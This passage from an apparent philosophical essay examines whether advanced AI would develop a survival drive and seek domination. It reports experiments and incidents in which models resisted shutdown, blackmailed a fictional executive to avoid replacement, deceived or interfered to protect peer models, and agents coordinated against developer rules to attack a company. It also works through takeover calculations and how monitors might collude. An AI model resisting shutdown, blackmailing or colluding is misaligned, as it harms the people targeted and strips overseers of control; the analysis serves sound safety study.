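An AI that could take power for itself might have no reason to do so. Premise 4 is that a superintelligent agent would have a survival drive, which would give it a reason. Natural selection produced this drive in animals, and some writers expect competition between AI systems to have the same effect. Others think language models pick it up from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to stay alive. The most influential argument is that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so an agent would have a reason to preserve itself even without either process.

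The origin of a drive for self-preservation affects how hard it would be to remove. Developers might train away a habit copied from stories. But an agent that can plan may work out again in every job that it can't finish if someone switches it off.

### Survival as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). One of his examples is a robot built only to play chess. It can't win games while it is off, so if winning is its only goal, it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to turn it off. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote his conclusion that AIs "will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their builders explicitly prevent it.

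Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) put this reasoning into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A small example shows the idea. Suppose an agent can steer the world into any one of ten end states. In one of them it has shut down, and in the other nine it is still running. We don't know its goal, so we give each state a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution. No state has an advantage over the others, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward:

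chance that shutdown is best = 1/10

If an agent can reach ten end states, one of which is shutdown, and its preferred state is chosen at random, it does better by staying on nine times out of ten, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. With a thousand end states, shutdown would be best only one time in a thousand. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in many environments, keeping options open is best for most possible goals, and shutdown closes nearly all of those options.

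The example depends on the random rewards. Suppose that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but that training has fixed the reward for shutdown at 0.95 whenever a person asks for it. Shutdown is then best if all nine other rewards fall below 0.95:

0.95^9 ≈ 0.63

The agent would now accept shutdown 63% of the time instead of 10%, and it would always accept if training had fixed the reward at 1. So the effect of training on an agent's goals matters at least as much as the number of end states.

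### Are trained goals like random ones?

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) tried to extend the result to trained agents. They assumed that training determines how an agent behaves only in situations it has already met, and that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. In a new situation, any goal that favours shutdown can be altered by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the agent can return to repeatedly. The altered goal fits the training just as well, but an agent that has it and cares enough about the future will prefer to stay on. If there are many such states, each goal that favours shutdown has many altered versions that favour staying on.

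Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption about training, arguing that a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour them in many situations its developers never tried. Someone who has never come across an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and listing more things they could do with the snake barely changes the odds that they will leave it alone. Similarly, a language model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

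An agent might also prefer to keep working but still stop when asked, because it cares what people want or because the request is a sign that something has gone wrong. Similarly, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what he finds on a walk, but he drops it when told to.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a different doubt in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that even an agent with random desires would be biased towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave it more options later, but he finds no separate bias towards self-preservation.

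Defenders reply that their argument doesn't assume random goals. Developers train AI systems to finish long and difficult tasks, and a system can't finish a task while it is shut off. As the tasks get longer, staying on will be useful more often. Developers can forbid a particular way of resisting shutdown, but they can't list every harmful step that a capable planner might find useful.

This is a good reason to expect some resistance, and Thorstad thinks few people would dispute that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene. He doubts that they would resist after people had warned them of a catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, and a catastrophe would badly set back most goals. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how the usefulness of survival compares with everything else the agent has learned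 to care about.

### Wild machines and domesticated ones

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition could produce self-preserving AI even if no developer wanted it. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds.

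Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own design at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's system has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, a system that convinced its owners they didn't need an off switch would tend to last longer than one that didn't.

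Boudry and Friederich object that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They have also produced fighting dogs, so the result depends on what the breeders want. AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and sell. For example, GPT-5 exists because its developers chose to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild.

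Commercial competition doesn't have to undermine this control. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aeroplane and engineers understand its inner workings less well.

They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems went feral, that is, began copying themselves without human supervision. The systems that were best at getting computing power and avoiding deletion would leave the most copies. After many generations, the survivors might well seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

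The comparison with dogs has a weakness, because a dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for. An AI might work this out and hide its selfishness until it had passed every test. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection presupposes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. They are right about natural selection, but the selfishness could have started in another way, for instance as a means to some goal, and breeders couldn't remove it if they couldn't see it. The dispute also concerns many competing systems, and whether selection could act on a single agent is a separate question.

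### Tests of resistance to shutdown

In 2025 the American group Palisade Research tested whether language models would accept being shut down in the middle of a task. As Thorstad describes the study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

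When the instructions told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Resistance in Grok 4 fell to 2% when the instructions put shutdown above everything else. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted more often when told they would never run again, which looks more like trying to survive than trying to finish the math problems.

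A team at Google DeepMind then repeated the test in a slightly different form. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how often the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the step that would shut it down, in 1,000 runs of each version:

| Instructions to the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Finish the problems; a shutdown warning comes partway through | 7% |
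| The same, with advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. Its written reasoning suggests it was often confused. In 89% of the runs in which it failed to comply despite advance notice, that reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clearest instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs.

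Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, though a mild preference for survival remains possible. Palisade's clarifications worked less well, even when the DeepMind team tried them, so the result depends heavily on the exact wording. Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would matter in a system that ran millions of times.

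People who expect AI to preserve itself as a means to other goals can accept most of this. A model that avoids shutdown to finish a maths test is doing what Omohundro predicted. The models' compliance when they had nothing left to finish also fits his argument. The experiments are mainly evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake. They also show that clear instructions can outweigh the usefulness of survival in these models, at least when only a few maths problems are at stake.

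### Blackmail and science fiction

The behavior reported in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to the email of a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

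Most models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and told them that their replacement had the same goals. If survival were only a means to those goals, the models should have had no reason to use blackmail to avoid being replaced. But some models wrote that nobody could verify the claim about the replacement, so the result doesn't settle whether survival was only a means.

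The test was also contrived, since the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Wyatt Walls, whose own test suggested that the self-preservation depended on one line of the instructions. Walls thought it fairly obvious what the line was hinting at, but he worried that a single line could matter so much, because many real instructions will be badly written. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with about 7% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model blackmailed him because it knew he was fictional.

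Anthropic later said it believed the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. According to The Next Web (2026), science fiction writers have spent decades imagining what a machine would do if someone tried to switch it off, and Claude imitated those stories when placed in a similar situation. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers thought science fiction was the most likely source.

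According to Anthropic, showing Claude examples of good behaviour was not enough to correct the problem, and teaching the model why the bad behaviour was wrong worked better. The company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. That shows training can suppress the behaviour, but it doesn't show where the behaviour came from, because the same training might also suppress a drive with another origin. Blackmail would harm an executive just as much if the model had learned it from fiction.

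### Evidence from 2026

Researchers have also found models that protect other models. tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni* describes a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which researchers gave seven models routine tasks, such as assessing another model's performance. Doing the task properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven often protected the other model, although nobody had asked them to. Most used deception or interference, while Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly and called the shutdown unethical. The models more often protected those they had got on well with, but they also protected strangers.

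In a similar study from Stuttgart and Oxford, agents had to supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. They tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which cites the German newspaper *Bild*. One agent compared a shutdown to killing if the system's memory would be lost.

Saving another model does nothing to help with the task, so Omohundro's argument explains this behaviour poorly. Imitation explains it better, because people write a great deal about loyalty and the wrongness of killing. The DeepMind results suggest checking whether models would still protect each other if their instructions clearly ruled it out.

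IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that an OpenAI model, during everyday work as a researcher's assistant, learned from a conversation that a system update would shut it down. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It left notes for whoever took over, warned the researcher, asked for the access it needed and moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not regard this as misaligned, but he said preparing for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

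A conscientious human assistant would have done much the same. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) scores self-preservation from 1 to 10 and allows for such cases by reserving scores of 3 and 4 for minor signs that fit ordinary reasoning about continuing a task better than deliberate self-preservation. Agents in real incidents can also have motives other than self-preservation. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how a test was scored.

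*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it doesn't mean self-preservation is unlikely. None of the studies gave strong grounds for predicting what models do outside the laboratory. Nobody can safely run the most realistic test, in which a capable system could actually escape, so better evidence may come slowly.

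### From survival to domination

Even a strong survival drive isn't a wish to dominate. Most people want to stay alive, and they do it by eating, locking their doors and seeing a doctor. Dogs have survived very well by being useful to people. An agent has a reason to dominate others only if they threaten it and domination looks safer than the alternatives.

Suppose that an agent at peace with people has a 1% chance of permanent shutdown each year. It could instead try to seize control, with a 90% chance of success. Failure would mean immediate shutdown, and success would make it safe for ever. If it stays at peace, its chance of lasting n years is:

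chance of surviving n years = 0.99^n

Over one year, the agent has a 99% chance of surviving if it keeps the peace and a 90% chance if it rebels. Over ten years, the chances are about equal. Over a hundred years, peace gives it only a 37% chance, so an agent that cared only about surviving the century would rebel. An agent that needed to keep running for just an afternoon to finish a report would have no reason to rebel.

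Long-term goals therefore make a survival drive much more dangerous, and so does greater ability, because it improves the odds of success. This is close to Hobbes's case for striking first. But the calculation leaves out several reasons an agent might not rebel. If it depended on people to repair its hardware, a takeover would not keep it safe forever. People could also make peace safer for the agent by promising to store it rather than delete it, if it had reason to believe them. And an agent that cared about people might choose peace even when rebellion gave it a better chance of survival.

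### Choosing a machine's motives

Developers could try to remove the survival drive itself. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins in a grid without preferring longer games to shorter ones. Such an agent does its best in whatever time it has, but doesn't try to get more time. Thorstad objects that this makes the agent less useful. In a game that yields one coin if it stays short and a hundred if the agent presses a button to extend it, an ordinary agent will always press the button. An agent that is neutral about game length presses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The added safety might justify that loss, but a company that accepted it would be at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't.

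In 2008, Hibbard instead proposed changing what the agent cares about. Under his new social contract, a mind may have much more than normal human intelligence only if it values the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had remarked that a greater intelligence will always find a way round safeguards devised by a lesser one. Hibbard replied that people can choose a machine's motives, and that a machine with the right motives won't want to get round the safeguards.

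Hibbard saw that the details would be tricky. The machine would have to recognise people and their feelings, so he wanted it to learn how from the general human consensus and keep relearning as people changed. It would give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, so that a contented majority could not oppress a minority. It would acquire more computing power only if it predicted a net gain in the happiness of others. Hibbard also saw that a machine trying to reduce unhappiness might kill people who were inconsolable, so he proposed counting the dead as maximally unhappy, so that a death would never improve the total.

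Each of these rules creates new problems. A machine that judged satisfaction by what people expressed could raise its score by changing what they said without improving their lives. It might also persuade people to change the consensus it was supposed to learn from. That consensus has often excluded people, as it did in the colonies Hume described. If death counts as worse than any life, the machine has a reason to forbid mountaineering and to keep alive someone in agony who wants to die. The machine would also decide for itself whether its growth was good for everyone else.

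Developers would also need to know whether they had succeeded. The experiments on shutdown and blackmail show how hard it is to infer a model's motives from its behaviour, even when the model writes out its reasoning. A machine that cared about people might pass the same tests as one that was waiting for a chance to act against them. Hibbard's rule would have to bind every developer as well, including companies and governments that would prefer a machine devoted to their own profit or power. He hoped his proposed public campaign would lead to the necessary laws.

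Concern for others might strengthen the survival drive. A machine that believed it was making billions of people happier would have a strong reason not to let a few of them switch it off. For Hibbard's machine to allow this, it would have to give great weight to people's wish to stop it, even when it was confident that they were making a mistake.

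## Could other AI systems or governments take the place of equals?

A superintelligent agent would have no equals among people, but other AI systems might be its equals. Several companies are building AI systems, and if those systems stayed close in ability, they might restrain one another much as roughly equal people do. Governments might also keep any one system from getting too far ahead, or offer it terms that made peace worthwhile. If any of these checks would work reliably, premise 5 is false.

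### Could one system pull ahead for good?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson expected many AI systems to improve at similar speeds. He argued that technologies mostly advance through many small inventions, and that inventors copy, buy and sell one another's work. Britain industrialised first, for example, but Germany and the United States had caught up by about 1900. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might improve the abilities it uses to do research. Each improvement would help it find the next, so a project slightly ahead of the others could soon be far ahead.

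In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to take complete control of the world. He thinks whether a project gains such a lead depends mainly on how long its system takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Competing projects are usually a few months or years apart. If the change takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together, with none far ahead.

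A large lead isn't always decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to rule the world. It had few bombs at first, and conquering the Soviet Union would have taken enormous resources and many lives even with more of them. Bostrom argues that an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back than a government.

A short lead could also become permanent if it lasted long enough for the leader to sabotage its rivals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent machine would have a reason to do this, since the people who built it could also build a competitor.

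### How close are the leading systems?

So far, the evidence favours Hanson. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which language model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

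The count includes changes between models from the same company, so it exaggerates how often the lead passed to a competitor. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98. Some changes also depended on differences too small to show which model was better. In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, with a margin of error of several points. Such a small difference is still good evidence that the two were close.

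Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open models lagged the best closed models by four months on average. The lag grows to six months if an open model has to outscore a closed model to count as having caught up. Even six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests that developers can't see in advance, and companies sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves.

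Countries are further apart in AI capability than companies are. American developers have built every leading model since 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

### What is a lead worth?

A lead of four months can be small or enormous, depending on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose that something we can measure, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, doubles at a steady rate, and that a rival follows the same path some time behind. The leader's advantage is then:

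advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

This is only arithmetic, not a forecast, but it shows how much depends on the doubling time:

| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 times | 3 times | 11 times |
| Four months | 2 times | 16 times | about 400 times |
| Seven months | 3.4 times | 128 times | about 38,000 times |

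Three rivals working together might beat a leader with a twofold advantage, whereas a leader with a 400-fold advantage would outmatch hundreds of rivals even if their abilities added up perfectly. Being able to do tasks 400 times as long doesn't necessarily make a system 400 times as powerful, but the gap in ability would be much larger than any we see between competing systems today.

The calculation assumes that the rival stays the same length of time behind the leader. The rival might catch up if its AI researchers also became faster, or if it stole the leader's methods. It might fall further behind if the leader kept its best system secret and used it only for research.

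The evidence for faster progress is mixed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came in April 2024, roughly when models trained to reason at length before answering arrived. METR's time horizon also began to grow faster later that year. But Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, which looks like one acceleration followed by a steady pace. At that rate, the average gap of eight points between open and closed models would take almost seven months to close, which also suggests that the four-month estimate is too low.

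Developers already use AI for much of their programming, so if AI research were about to accelerate uncontrollably, we might expect the line to be bending upwards. It could still bend later. AI could also be helping without bending the line, if research is getting harder at the same time.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models play the same complex board game repeatedly, and reports little sign that they learn from the experience. A machine that improved itself by doing research would presumably need to learn in this way. The newsletter also summarises JS Denain and Anson Ho's argument that predictions of rapid transformation often rest only on the growing ability of AI models, without serious analysis of how hard the new technology would be to build. That difficulty is relevant to domination too, because an agent that had designed a better weapon would still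 have to manufacture it.

### Would rival systems oppose one another?

Parity is useful only if the systems don't join forces. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that people can prevent this. He objects to the assumption that weak humans would face a united group of machines, and describes an arrangement in which nobody has to trust any one system. AI systems compete to propose plans, and other systems look for flaws in them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry it out in small steps, and still others monitor the work and report to people.

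According to Drexler, secret cooperation is harder among many different AI systems with opposing goals and little communication than among a few similar systems that can talk freely. It is harder still if one defector can ruin the plot. He thinks companies have ordinary reasons to choose the first arrangement, since a critic with a different background is more likely to notice a mistake.

The importance of using different systems is easy to see with numbers. Suppose that ten systems watch for a plot, and that each has a 50% chance of staying silent when it finds one. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is:

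0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

If they are copies of one model and always make the same decision, the chance is 50%. Models from competing companies would probably fall between these cases, because they are trained differently but on much of the same text.

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents cooperated against their developer's rules. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a METR report, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a hacking test, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

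The incident shows that restricting communication can fail and that agents can organise themselves on a large scale. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. But the incident doesn't show that competing companies' systems would combine, because about 95% of the agents were instances of one OpenAI model and the rest were instances of another. The agents also weren't trying to take power. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain part of their behaviour.

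Companies therefore have reasons to create the conditions Drexler considers dangerous as well as those he considers safe. Running many copies of the best available model is simpler than combining several different models, and copies that share what they learn can do more. How common the safer conditions become will depend partly on how much companies are willing to pay for them.

Powerful systems with different goals might also combine because fighting is wasteful. Suppose two machines are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a third of the resources they both want. Each would get, on average, a third of the original resources by fighting, but half by agreeing to equal shares. People often fail to make such agreements because they can't trust the other side to keep them. Machines might solve this problem by jointly building a successor that pursued a mixture of their goals and then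 handing control to it.

A singleton could arise this way without any system pulling ahead. This would be hard, because each machine would have to check that the successor hadn't been designed to betray it, and even developers understand little of what happens inside today's models. But if superintelligent machines could manage it, parity between them might only delay the rise of a single ruler.

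### Would a balance among machines protect people?

Even if AI systems stayed independent, they might restrain one another without limiting what they did to people. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were strong enough to worry about one another, so they were careful about how much each received when they divided Poland. The balance between them helped decide the shares, but it did not stop them from taking all of Poland's territory by 1795.

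A balance of power sometimes protects a weaker party. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies, and in 1896 the two empires agreed to leave its central region independent because each preferred that to the other controlling it. Siam still lost land to both. People might survive between powerful machines in a similar way, but only as long as each machine would rather leave them alone than let a rival take what they own.

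Hanson gives a more hopeful argument in his blog post *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares living among much more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retired person has few skills to offer and doesn't need the locals to share his values, but he needs them to respect his property. Hanson argues that people could prosper if robots kept the peace with them using the same law they used among themselves. Robots would have their own reasons to support that law, and a robot that robbed people would threaten a system other robots relied on.

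The difficulty is that the law would have to be the same for humans and machines. European settlers in America respected one another's property while taking land from the people who already lived there. Hart and Hume both allowed for exclusions of this kind. Weaker machines might object to robbing humans for fear of being next, but they would have less to fear if the line between humans and machines were so clear that nobody expected the robbery to spread.

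A balance among AI systems could help people more directly if some of the systems worked on their behalf. *The Epoch Brief* reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given partners early access to the model to find and fix such weaknesses. This small example of using a powerful system to protect others worked because the company controlled the model and chose to share it.

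### Could states deter one another?

Governments don't have to match a superintelligent agent if they can stop anyone from building one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could upset the balance of power between states and make a great war more likely. They propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state seemed close to getting an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bombing the data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would gain much by trying.

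The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear states avoid attacking one another because the victim could still strike back. But a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the AI is too capable to stop, so rivals must notice the danger early. They can see a large new data centre by satellite, but they may not notice when researchers discover a better training method and use it in an existing one.

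Suppose a government needs two months to detect a dangerous AI project, decide what to do and attack. If the system's abilities double every four months, they will grow by a factor of about 1.4 in that time. If they double every two weeks, they will grow by a factor of about 20. A threat of attack that works against slow progress could therefore fail against fast progress, because the attack could come too late. Knowing this, a nervous government might attack early, perhaps because of a false alarm.

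States would also try to deter the people building the system. Once a superintelligent agent existed, they could try to deter the agent itself by threatening its hardware. This could work only if the agent wanted to keep running, so a survival drive would make it easier to threaten as well as more dangerous. But the threat would do little to deter an agent that had copies its enemies couldn't find or could disable their weapons first.

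Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors by controlling advanced chips and protecting the strongest models from theft. This makes sense when a model could help someone hack a power grid or design a virus, but it may conflict with parity. Open models make it harder for one company to dominate because they give many people access to systems only months behind the best, including people who want to do harm. Tight controls reduce the risk of misuse but may leave only a few companies or governments able to challenge the leader.

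As of early October 2026, this kind of deterrence was still mainly a proposal. Governments would first need to agree on what counts as a bid for domination, or the threat would be too unclear to prevent one.

### Could governments agree on limits?

Yudkowsky and Soares think governments should prevent the race to build superintelligence by treaty. They want an international authority to monitor advanced computer chips, and they suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024, or the equivalent, without supervision. They argue that no competitor would be safe from a superintelligent machine, not even the country that built it, so every government would gain from a ban.

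The chip industry's dependence on a few companies makes such a treaty more practical. Inspectors could count chips at the factories and check the buildings that used most of them. But a limit based on chips would need frequent revision. If a dangerous system needed at least 10,000 chips and better methods halved that number every year, it would need only about ten after ten years.

Governments could also violate an AI treaty in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The treaty had no inspectors who could have discovered this. An AI treaty would need much better enforcement, because a single violation might be enough to create a system that nobody could control.

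An authority strong enough to inspect every data centre and overrule every government might itself be close to a singleton. It could be democratic and strictly limited, but Bostrom has warned that a repressive world government could be so stable that people might never remove it. People could create an institution able to dominate everyone while trying to stop a machine from doing so. The institution would still depend on human officials, at least until it automated their work.

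By early October 2026, governments had not agreed to any binding international limit on the ability of AI systems. Such a limit would be most useful before a large gap opens between the leading system and everyone else. After that, it might even protect the leading system by stopping others from building similar ones.

### Would legal rights give an AI a reason for peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with those of people. Each side has reason to fear that the other will destroy or disempower it, so each may want to act first. This is close to Hobbes's account of war between equals.

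Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages would make peace more attractive. People and AI systems could then trade repeatedly, and either side would lose the gains from future trade if it attacked. A right not to suffer needless harm wouldn't have this effect, because it would give AI systems nothing to trade with.

Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in a day an AI can write 1,000 reports or do 100 repairs, while a person can write one report or do one repair. Each repair takes the AI as long as ten reports. If it gives a person five reports in exchange for doing a repair, it saves the time it needs to write five more, and the person gets five reports instead of the one he could have written.

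But this assumes that the AI's time is limited and that it can't take what the person has. If it could run another copy of itself on the electricity and land that the person used, the copy would do 100 repairs a day instead of the person's one. Taking the resources would then be worth more to the AI than trading.

The same problem affects the reason to keep the peace. Suppose trade with people is worth 3 units a year to the AI, everything people own would be worth 10, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. An AI that cared only about its expected gain would attack if its chance of success was above 30%. That chance would rise as its abilities grew, and the value of human labour to it would probably fall.

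Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore suits a time when people and machines can still harm each other. Even then, it could make machines more powerful, because a machine that owned property could buy computing power and hire people. Few governments seem inclined to try it, and the US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

If a superintelligent agent became too strong for any court to punish, its contracts with people would hold only as long as it was willing to keep them. It might keep them because other powerful machines insisted on it, as Hanson hopes, or because its developers had succeeded in making it want to.

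## What happens to other species when one agent has no rival?

Deterrence, trade and legal rights can protect people only while they have something to threaten or offer, and other species can't bargain at all. Ecological limits have kept most dominant species from overrunning the rest, so the effect of an unrivalled machine on nature depends partly on whether those limits would apply to it.

### The usual limits on a dominant species

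Canadian lynx live mostly on snowshoe hares. When hares are plentiful, the lynx multiply, and their hunting helps to make hares scarce. Many lynx then starve or stop breeding, the hares recover, and the cycle begins again about every ten years. A predator that depends on one kind of prey usually can't wipe it out, because it runs out of food first.

Disease spreads more easily as a species becomes more crowded. Other predators eat some of its members, and competitors take some of its food. Its prey also evolve. If cheetahs catch the slowest gazelles in each generation, the next generation will be slightly faster, and the cheetahs will have to improve to catch as many as before.

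Humans escaped much of this because tools change faster than bodies. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as "Cellarius", thought machines were already evolving incomparably faster than living things, according to a chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), by the ecologist Salvador Pueyo.

In *Humanity’s diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) explain how technology let people reach new prey and overcome its defences. Swimming in schools helps protect many fish from ordinary predators but makes them easy to net. When one species runs out, people move on to another.

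Such a predator is dangerous because it can switch prey. In *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers in North Pacific marine food webs*, researchers added an animal that could eat almost anything to about 100 simulated food webs, with an average of 41 species each. About four species per web died out even when the animal fed strongly on none of them, and about eight died out when it fed strongly on half of its possible prey.

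### The loss of the largest animals

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews what happened to large animals as humans spread around the world. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, 46 died out, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. Very few small animals or plants disappeared in the same period.

Most extinctions in Australia and New Guinea came 60,000 to 40,000 years ago, those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand's came about 600 years ago. In regions that no earlier human species had reached, the well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

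The main rival explanation is climate change. Svenning and colleagues reject it because large animals had survived many earlier ice ages, some of them harsher than the last. Elephants and their relatives, for example, had lived in Europe for 18 million years. Ancient spores from fungi that grow on dung provide more direct evidence, because they become rare when large plant-eaters do. At several sites in North America and Australia, the spores became rare while the climate was stable.

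The case against humans has gaps. Archaeologists have found no kill sites in Australia or New Guinea, and in South America people hunted some of the lost species for thousands of years before the animals vanished. Slow losses can explain that, though a quick slaughter can't. If a population can grow by 5% a year and hunters kill 6%, it shrinks by about 1% a year. Hunters would hardly notice the change from one year to the next, but after 500 years less than 1% of the animals would be left.

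Africa and southern Asia lost fewer species. Svenning and colleagues suggest that animals there had time to adapt as human ancestors slowly became better hunters, and that local diseases kept human numbers down. Prey adaptation and disease are among the usual limits on a dominant species, and both were weaker where humans arrived suddenly with good weapons.

### Hunting and farming today

*The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compared people with other predators using 2,125 estimates of the share of a population that predators kill each year. People typically kill adult fish at 14 times the rate of other predators, and large carnivores at nine times, according to Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed* (2015). They kill adult deer and similar animals at about the same rate as other predators. Killing adults is especially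 harmful because they are the ones that breed. But researchers mostly measure these rates in populations that people already exploit, so the figures don't describe wild animals in general.

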